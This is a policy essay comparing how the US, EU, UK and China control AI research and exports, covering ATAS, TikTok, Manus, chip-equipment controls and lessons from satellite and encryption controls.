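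According to the UK government's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)*, applicants for a certificate describe their project, past studies, jobs, publications and funding, name two referees, and wait at least 30 working days for a decision. Someone whose application fails can appeal, but must wait 90 days before applying again for the same work at the same institution. A researcher needs a new certificate if the content of the project changes, and a student also needs one if the main supervisor changes.

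Suppose the university group building drone swarms to find forest fires worked in Manchester. Its Chinese doctoral student would need an ATAS certificate before starting, even if nothing in the project was on a control list, whereas an American student would not. With the certificate, the Chinese student could read all the group's code in Manchester without an export licence. But if the flight controller was on a list, the group would need a licence to email it to the partner laboratory in Brazil, and the student would need one to take it home to Wuhan. If the student later switched from finding fires to tracking people, they would need a new certificate, so officials could review the project again in light of its greater military value.

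ATAS is in some ways a better review of research than a deemed-export rule, because it happens before the work begins and covers a whole field without needing a technical description of AI. But officials judge applicants by their research plans and personal histories, and do not see the results. The scheme also exempts people with a Global Talent visa, which is for accomplished or promising researchers, from needing a certificate for a research job. It covers employers only if they hold a licence to sponsor students, as universities do, so an AI company in London can normally hire a foreign engineer without an ATAS certificate.

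### China's technology catalogue and TikTok

China's regulations on importing and exporting technology, in force since 2002, classify technologies as free, restricted or prohibited, separately for import and export. Companies can trade free technologies after registering the contract, need a licence for restricted ones and may not trade prohibited ones. The regulations cover transfers through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation, including patent licences and technical services.

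A Chinese company that wants to export a restricted technology applies twice. It first asks the commerce authorities for a letter of intent, which they and the science authorities decide on within 30 working days. The company may begin substantive negotiations with the foreign buyer only after it receives this letter. Once the contract is signed, it applies for the export licence. Officials can therefore stop a deal before the parties have agreed on a price, which American licensing officers seldom have the chance to do.

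In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to sell the app's American business. On 28 August, while buyers were negotiating, China's commerce and science ministries updated the export catalogue for the first time since 2008. They added several AI techniques to the restricted group, including speech recognition, speech synthesis, automatic marking of exam papers, and data analysis for recommending content to individual users. The last entry covered the recommendation algorithm that made TikTok valuable, so ByteDance now needed Chinese approval to sell it abroad. The company said it would comply.

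The entry gave Beijing a say in a sale that Washington was trying to force, and it still mattered five years later. When the two governments agreed on the outline of a new deal in September 2025, Chinese officials said they would review the export of technology and the licensing of intellectual property under Chinese law. The deal closed in January 2026, and a joint venture with mostly non-Chinese investors took over TikTok's American app. ByteDance kept just under 20 per cent. It licensed the algorithm to the venture instead of selling it outright, and the venture was to retrain it on American users' data.

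None of the AI techniques added to China's export control catalogue in 2020 has an obvious link to weapons. The catalogue is a poor guide to military risk because it requires a licence for a program that marks essays but not for many programs that would be more useful to an army. It is better suited to protecting technologies in which Chinese companies are strong.

### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus makes AI agents that carry out tasks such as market research, coding and data analysis. The Chinese start-up Butterfly Effect developed Manus and then moved its headquarters to Singapore. The American company Meta bought Manus in a deal announced in late December 2025 and worth more than $2 billion. In January 2026 Chinese regulators began reviewing whether the sale broke laws on export control and technology transfer, according to Small (2026) in *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI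 Startup Manus*. In March the authorities barred two of the founders from leaving China.

On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, prohibited Meta's completed acquisition of Manus and ordered the companies to undo it. The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* quotes the order as banning "foreign investment" in Manus. This wording suggests that a review that began partly over exports ended under investment-screening powers.

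The NDRC gave no detailed reasons, and its grounds for claiming authority over a Singapore company are unclear. IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* reports that China treats technology built in the country by domestic teams as a domestic asset, and that Manus still had developers in Beijing and Wuhan. The Decoder says the core team had moved to Singapore. If most of the engineers had left, the order implies that a company cannot escape Chinese control just by moving. A person briefed on the decision told the Financial Times that it was mostly meant as a warning against similar deals and as leverage before a summit between Xi Jinping and Trump. None of these accounts gives a military use of Manus as the reason.

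The companies complied. In June Meta stopped sharing data with Manus and shut Manus staff out of its internal systems, according to Key4biz's *Meta, la startup AI Manus torna indipendente dopo il blocco dell’acquisizione*. In August Manus told users that it would have to delete some of the data they had created since the sale. Manus became independent again on 1 September. China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) called this a rare unwinding of a major cross-border technology deal. Exame's *Sob pressão de Pequim, IA Manus se separa da Meta* (2026) reports that the founders and investors had bought the company back, and that on 8 October its parent announced raising more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital.

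### How the four systems differ

| | United States | EU | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does sharing controlled technology with a foreign colleague at home need a licence? | Often, as a deemed export | Usually not until the colleague takes it abroad | No, except for weapons of mass destruction, but the colleague may need an ATAS certificate | Probably, under the Export Control Law |
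| Which research is exempt? | Published work, and research that the team intends and is free to publish | Work already public, and basic research without a practical aim | Much the same as the EU | No general exemption in the technology regulations, though some export-control notices have one |
| Can officials control an unlisted item by writing to one company? | Yes, with an is-informed letter | Yes, for the uses in Articles 4 and 5 | Yes, for weapons of mass destruction and some military uses | Yes, on grounds that include national security |

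Of the three, China has the rules closest to those of the United States on sharing controlled technology with foreign colleagues. Its Export Control Law of 2020, which is separate from the technology catalogue, applies when Chinese citizens or organisations provide controlled items to foreign people or organisations. The wording does not require anything to cross a border, so read literally, the law covers explaining controlled technology to a foreign colleague in a Beijing laboratory.

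The American research exemption is the broadest for AI because it covers applied work and unpublished drafts. A German and an American group could write the same paper on a listed technology, and only the German group would need permission to submit it to a journal in Tokyo.

All four governments can impose controls on a single company by notice, without first writing a public rule, but the Europeans must base the notice on narrower grounds. Under Article 4, an authority could tell a company in Paris that it needs a licence to sell its model to a particular missile maker. The authority could hardly use Article 4 to require a licence for every foreigner, as the Commerce Department did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because most foreign users have no connection to weapons or embargoed armies. A member state might try Article 9 on grounds of public security, but even then the company's foreign employees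 in France could ordinarily keep working on the model.

Britain has had a broader power since 2022. Its government can inform an exporter that an unlisted item needs a licence because it may be for the armed forces, police or intelligence services of an embargoed destination, and China counts as one for this purpose. This is close to the American control on military-intelligence users that Commerce cited against Anthropic. China's Export Control Law also requires an exporter to apply for a licence if officials notify it that an unlisted product, technology or service may endanger national security. The law does not limit this to military uses, so a Chinese official could justify a letter about a general AI model more easily than an American official could.

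## The argument over whether export controls suit AI

In 2019 Leung and colleagues, who studied AI governance at Oxford and ETH Zurich, argued that the United States would gain little from new export controls on AI and could lose a good deal. BIS was then deciding what to do about its long list of emerging technologies. Some of their reasons have since weakened, mainly because the most capable models now run on a few companies' servers and customers use them over the internet.

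### The 2019 argument

Leung and colleagues thought that export controls could delay a rival only under two conditions:

- **Market power.** The countries applying the control must supply so much of the item that buyers cannot easily go elsewhere.
- **An item that is hard to move.** Customs officers can stop a large machine that has to leave through a port, but they cannot stop a file that fits on a thumb drive.

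In their view, most parts of AI met neither condition. The United States had a clear monopoly on few components, and allies that made the same things might not adopt the same rules. Anyone could send algorithms and software abroad over the internet. The exception was the equipment and expertise for designing and making AI chips, where a few democracies still had an advantage.

Much of what a rival wants is skill, such as an experienced researcher's sense of where the next breakthrough may lie. A government can control skill only by restricting where people work and whom they talk to.

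Leung and colleagues then describe the drawbacks of export controls. Firms would lose foreign sales and so have less money for research. Foreign researchers might leave or never come, and more than half of the top AI researchers in the United States were foreign nationals, with the largest group from China. Allies, whose support the controls needed, would see the United States as nationalistic and aggressive. Rivalry with China would also grow, making it harder for the two countries to work together on problems such as AI safety.

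Leung and colleagues contrasted the AI industry with the early Cold War, when American firms led the world in products such as radar and strategic industries depended on government money. The leading AI companies fund their own research, earn much of their income abroad and employ many people with international loyalties. The researchers concluded that export controls were at best a niche tool. They preferred better science education, faster visas, and cooperation with allies and sometimes with China.

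They asked how the United States could keep its technological lead. They did not propose export controls as a way to review research, and their argument does not settle whether controls work well for that purpose. A licence requirement that did nothing to preserve the American lead could still make an official examine a targeting program before a foreign army receives it.

### Ten policy tools compared

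Two years later Fischer and colleagues, including Leung and Dafoe, compared ten tools the US government could use to influence AI. They ranked export controls third by likely use for national security, behind research funding and limits on foreign investment. They wrote that officials were already using such controls and would probably use them more. The ranking was a forecast, not a recommendation, so it does not contradict the 2019 article. The possible downsides they listed included a weaker American industry, retaliation by other countries and a loss of trust.

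They also sorted the tools by purpose. For learning what AI researchers are doing, the only tool they listed was federal funding.

Of the tools on their list, prepublication screening most resembles a review of research. Scientists show a draft to a government body before publishing it. The United States tried this with cryptography. In 1979 the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) warned that published papers were endangering its work. A group of academics and NSA staff rejected compulsory review and recommended that the agency invite authors to submit papers. The NSA would have to return each paper promptly and explain any objection.

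In practice the NSA asked for few changes, but it did demand that Ralph Merkle, a researcher at Xerox, withhold a paper on fast encryption. Xerox complied, but one of the paper's reviewers leaked a version online, and the agency dropped its demand. Fischer and colleagues doubted that a similar scheme would attract many AI researchers, who are far more numerous and publish quickly, unless national security concerns rose substantially.

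Cryptographers had reason to cooperate with screening because it covered only the content of the paper, and the author could refuse. An export licence is compulsory and depends on the recipient. A government would learn more from screening than from licensing about whether a paper on drone swarms was dangerous, but it would have no power over an author who ignored the result.

### Chip-making equipment

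Flynn shared the doubts about controlling general AI software in 2020 but was much more hopeful about controlling hardware. He compared general software libraries to a machine shop where people make specialised tools. American companies give these libraries away, partly because outside programmers improve them for free and new employees already know how to use them. A company that wants its software to spread has no reason to help the government restrict its export. Flynn expected controls to cut Americans off from a community of programmers that would continue without them.

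Chip-making equipment is easier to control. By Flynn's figures, American firms made 47 per cent of it, Japanese firms 30 per cent and Dutch firms 17 per cent. Each year a single company made a few dozen advanced photolithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. They sold for about $116 million each, and the company could not keep up with demand. Such a machine cannot be sent over the internet, and its maker would soon notice if one went missing.

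Flynn advised governments to control chipmaking equipment before controlling chips, because a country that can buy the equipment but not the chips will start making its own chips. His example was the Chinese supercomputer TaihuLight. After US controls stopped Intel from supplying processors for it, China used a domestic design, which it may have manufactured with imported equipment. Less than a year and a half later, TaihuLight was the fastest computer in the world. Intel lost the sale, and the Chinese chip industry gained experience and hundreds of millions of dollars.

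TaihuLight shows that substitution is possible, but it is weaker evidence that Chinese firms could replace the millions of chips that commercial AI needs, because a government will pay for a prestige project that no company could justify. BIS tightened its rules on advanced chips and chip-making equipment at the same time, in October 2022, so nobody has tested the sequence that Flynn recommended.

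The chip controls clearly cause Chinese companies trouble. Many have rented chips abroad that they could not buy, and BIS wrote its November 2026 rule largely to stop this. It is much harder to say how far the controls have slowed Chinese AI, because nobody can observe what Chinese laboratories would have built with unlimited chips.

Computing power is scarce even for American developers. By May 2026 Anthropic had agreed to pay a competitor, xAI, $1.25 billion a month to rent capacity, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). If a leading developer will pay that much to use more chips, a laboratory that cannot legally buy the best ones is probably at a disadvantage. The exception Leung and colleagues made for chip production is therefore still well supported.

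### The case for controlling models

Leung and colleagues treated AI mainly as algorithms and software that anyone could copy. That description still fits much of the field, but the most capable models of 2026 are easier to control.

Few companies can build a leading AI model. According to AI Frontiers, Meta planned to invest $125 billion in 2026, more than Germany's defence budget, and its models still did not match those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Officials can therefore regulate many of the leading models through a handful of American companies.

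These companies also have their own commercial reasons to keep the weights secret. Flynn recalled that many AI researchers objected in 2019 when a research non-profit held back a trained model for fear of misuse. Now a developer that sells access to its best model seldom wants to give the model away. Flynn observed that firms protect expensive, specialised software from piracy, which makes controls on it easier to enforce. The same reasoning applies to today's closed models, even though they have many uses.

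The developer of a hosted model can also cut off its customers, as Anthropic did to every user of two models on the evening it received the June 2026 order.

Delaying rivals may also be more useful for AI than for most products. Suppose a new model can find serious flaws in the software that hospitals use, and foreign intelligence services need six months to get a comparable one. If the developer gives the model to the software makers immediately, they can repair many of the flaws before those services catch up.

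Some models also come close to being weapons. A model that writes working cyberattacks gives an intelligence service much of what it would want from a company selling cyberweapons. Governments require licences for arms exports even when the buyer could get similar arms elsewhere, partly because they do not want to supply an enemy themselves. This reason still applies when the exporting country lacks market power, although the control is then less effective.

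But defenders need the same models. According to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026), the June order also cut off ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Foreign software makers and security agencies cannot use the delay to repair anything if they lose access along with foreign spies. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, argued that Europe was better off without Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because their safeguards were too weak. Her argument is weakened by the fact that keeping the models out of Europe does not stop people elsewhere from using them to attack Europe.

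### How long an American lead lasts

A control on one model delays rivals only until they can get something similar. In June 2026 AI Frontiers described open-source models as "only months behind" the restricted ones, and judged OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had no export restriction, comparable to Fable 5. The article gives no method for measuring the gap, and a model may be close behind in writing but far behind in hacking. If the estimate is roughly right, a control on a single closed model loses most of its value within a year. The loss is immediate if customers can switch to an equally good model from another American company.

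Leung and colleagues argued in 2019 that export controls could not contain AI software. That is still true of open models, because nobody can withdraw a file that thousands of people have downloaded, and American export rules do not cover published weights. The argument is weaker for closed models, which were less important in 2019 than they are now.

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, makes the lead harder to protect. In September 2026 US security agencies issued an advisory accusing Chinese companies of doing this to American models on a large scale. Distillation does not require the weights, so a licence requirement for exporting them does not stop it. Restricting access to the models would make distillation harder, but a company in a restricted country could still use accounts opened by someone else.

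Supporters and critics of controls can both use this evidence. If Chinese developers have relied heavily on answers from American models, cutting off their access would slow them down, and the American lead is larger than a comparison of finished models suggests. If they have relied mostly on their own research, restricting access would slow them less. The advisory's accusation does not show which is closer to the truth.

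### What happened to American satellites

Leung and colleagues cite the satellite industry to show that controls hurt the firms they apply to. The Strom Thurmond Act put communications satellites, their components and related research on the munitions list. Leung and colleagues say this contributed to a fall in the US share of the world satellite component market from 90 per cent in 1995 to 56 per cent in 1999.

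The dates do not fit well with the claim that tighter controls caused the fall. The move to the munitions list took effect on 15 March 1999 (Department of Commerce, *Commercial Communications Satellites and Hot Section Technology*), when most of the period was already over. Satellites had been under the Commerce Department's looser rules from 1996 (Hoffner, 2020, *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*), so much of the fall came while the controls were relatively relaxed. Customers might have bought less once Congress passed the law in 1998, but that cannot explain the years before.

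Other studies that look at whole satellites over a longer period also find a decline. They include the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), an official survey, and *Export Controls and the U.S. Defense Industrial Base* (2008), an analysis for the Pentagon by Van Atta, Bittmann and colleagues. The Space Review, an online magazine, reports a steeper decline.

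| Source | What it measures | Earlier US share | Later US share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leung and colleagues | Satellite components | 90% in 1995 | 56% in 1999 |
| Air Force Research Laboratory | Revenue from making satellites | 63% in 1996–98 | 42% in 2002–06 |
| Van Atta and colleagues | Main contractors' share of commercial satellites in geosynchronous orbit | 68% in 1995–99 | 58% in 2000–06 |
| The Space Review | Commercial satellite manufacturing | 83% before the 1999 change | 50% afterwards |

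The American satellite industry blamed export controls for its loss of market share. The Los Angeles Times article *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says* describes a study by the Satellite Industry Association and a research firm, which found that the American share fell 30 percentage points in 2000 alone. The State Department replied that foreign competition and technical faults in American satellites also mattered. Via Satellite (2000), a trade magazine, said the controls were clearly hurting the industry, but acknowledged that it might be impossible to say how much of the decline they had caused.

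The Air Force laboratory's survey suggests that the damage came mainly from delay. Companies reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006 because of the ITAR, although the government refused less than 1 per cent of their licence applications. Approval for the agreements that let engineers share technical information with foreign customers took more than three months on average. However, the companies estimated the loss themselves, and many of them wanted looser rules.

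Van Atta and colleagues looked at who had bought satellites and were more sceptical. The only major customer they found that had permanently left American makers after 1999 was the Canadian operator Telesat. Arabsat gave the ITAR as its reason for not buying American satellites, but it had never bought one. European firms had entered the market aggressively before the rules changed, and demand had collapsed around the world. Launches are also so few that the American share jumped from 37 per cent in 2005 to 75 per cent in 2006.

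The longer record also proves little about the controls, because the figures vary so much from year to year. Hoffner found that the American share of manufacturing revenue reached 69 per cent in 2013, while satellites were still under the ITAR. *How Stringent Export Controls on Emerging Technologies Would Harm the U.S. Economy* (Ezell and Foote, 2019) puts it at 44 per cent in 2016, two years after the government loosened the rules.

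The controls probably did cost American firms some sales, mainly by making them slow and unpredictable suppliers. But the figures from 1995 and 1999 are poor evidence for this, so they should count for little in an argument about AI. Van Atta and colleagues give the 2019 article better support than its own statistic does. They doubted that strict American controls brought any security benefit, because European and American satellites were much alike by the 2000s, and they thought the rules had probably encouraged other governments to build their own industries.

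Predictions for AI and other new technologies are even less certain. Ezell and Foote assumed that controls would block 5 to 20 per cent of high-tech exports to China and other countries under arms embargoes, and estimated that this could cost American firms between $14.1 billion and $56.3 billion in exports over five years. BIS then controlled far fewer emerging technologies than its first list had suggested, so the estimate was never fairly tested.

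### What happened to encryption

Encryption supports the 2019 argument better, because it was software and it spread despite the controls. For years American companies could sell strong encryption at home but only much weaker versions abroad, while foreign firms sold strong products. Fischer and colleagues report that studies in the 1990s put the resulting losses to American companies in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The industry was campaigning against the rules at the time, so the figure may be too high.

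The rules also weakened security inside the United States. Many companies did not want to develop two versions of a product, so they made only the weaker one they could export. Congress had begun to object by 1993, and the Clinton administration announced looser rules in 1998.

The controls were still useful to the government, because the NSA used them to press manufacturers into weakening products during design. This presumably made some foreign communications easier to read for years. Export controls can therefore change what companies sell even when they fail to stop a technology from spreading.

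How well the comparison with AI holds depends on what a foreign competitor would need to build the technology. A good programmer with a published description and an ordinary computer could write encryption software. The same programmer could use a published machine-learning method, but could not train a leading model without a huge number of chips. The encryption example is therefore a good argument against controlling algorithms or small programs, but a much weaker one against controlling the largest closed models.

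### Foreign researchers

American developers still depend on foreign staff. AI Frontiers thought that keeping the June order in force for Anthropic's foreign employees would be like telling the company to stop developing future models. Officials relaxed the order for those employees after two weeks. That was too short to show whether they would leave the country, but the decision suggests that officials could not have kept the restriction on them for long without harming an American company.

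Earlier evidence on whether controls drive researchers away is mixed. Van Atta and colleagues found that some semiconductor companies had stopped hiring Chinese researchers because the deemed-export rules were risky and hard to follow. Universities told the same team that controls made their graduate schools less attractive to foreigners, but the available data did not confirm this. Companies may therefore turn people away before many researchers choose to leave.

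The government can also use visas to limit the spread of skill. Fischer and colleagues thought that stricter visa checks might be particularly good at keeping practical know-how from leaving the country, because people carry it with them. But a researcher who cannot enter the country cannot work for an American laboratory either, so Leung and colleagues' concern still applies.

### Allies and rivals

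Allied politicians reacted to the June order much as one would expect from the 2019 article. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the loss of Fable and Mythos could happen to anyone who relied too much on certain models. "It is never a good idea to have one option," he said, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). In France, the presidential candidate Gabriel Attal compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands, whose politics otherwise differ widely from Attal's, also called for more independence in AI, as did European companies.

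The European Commission was more restrained. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Euronews that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder. Within two weeks, EU officials had held talks with the White House about getting access back.

Some Europeans thought the alarm was excessive. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, accepted that the order might have been misguided or disproportionate, but argued that nobody should read it as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. Americans lost access to the models too, which supports his view. But a European company that builds its product on an American model has the same problem whether or not the US government meant to harm it.

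The satellite industry gives a reason to be cautious about angry customers' claims. After 1999, European firms advertised satellites as "ITAR-free", and American officials often cited these satellites as proof that the rules were driving buyers away. Hoffner reports that the leading maker of ITAR-free satellites had dropped the product line by 2013. Its most profitable model had never been free of controlled American parts, because some suppliers had neglected to get licences.

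European politicians may find independence in AI just as hard to achieve. AI Frontiers doubts that Europe can fund its own leading models through subsidies. European companies can more easily switch to open models, including Chinese ones, which many already choose because they are cheaper. American firms would then lose sales, and Europe still would not have a model as good as the one it lost. In early June, before the order, the EU had already launched an initiative to reduce its technological dependence, so not everything that follows will be a reaction to the order.

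The warning about rivalry with China is the hardest to test. China's interventions over TikTok and Manus fit the retaliation that Leung and colleagues feared, but China also wants to protect its own technology and might have done much the same without US controls on chip exports.

Offending allies matters most for controls on chip-making equipment, the most effective kind. The United States can cut off an American model by itself, but it needs help from the Japanese and Dutch governments to keep this equipment from China. By Flynn's figures, firms in those two countries made nearly half of the world's supply. AI Frontiers urges Europe to use this kind of leverage, together with Japan, South Korea and other countries that supply American AI companies. If an order restricting a chatbot angers Dutch politicians, it could therefore make it harder to control chip-making equipment, which all chatbots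 depend on.
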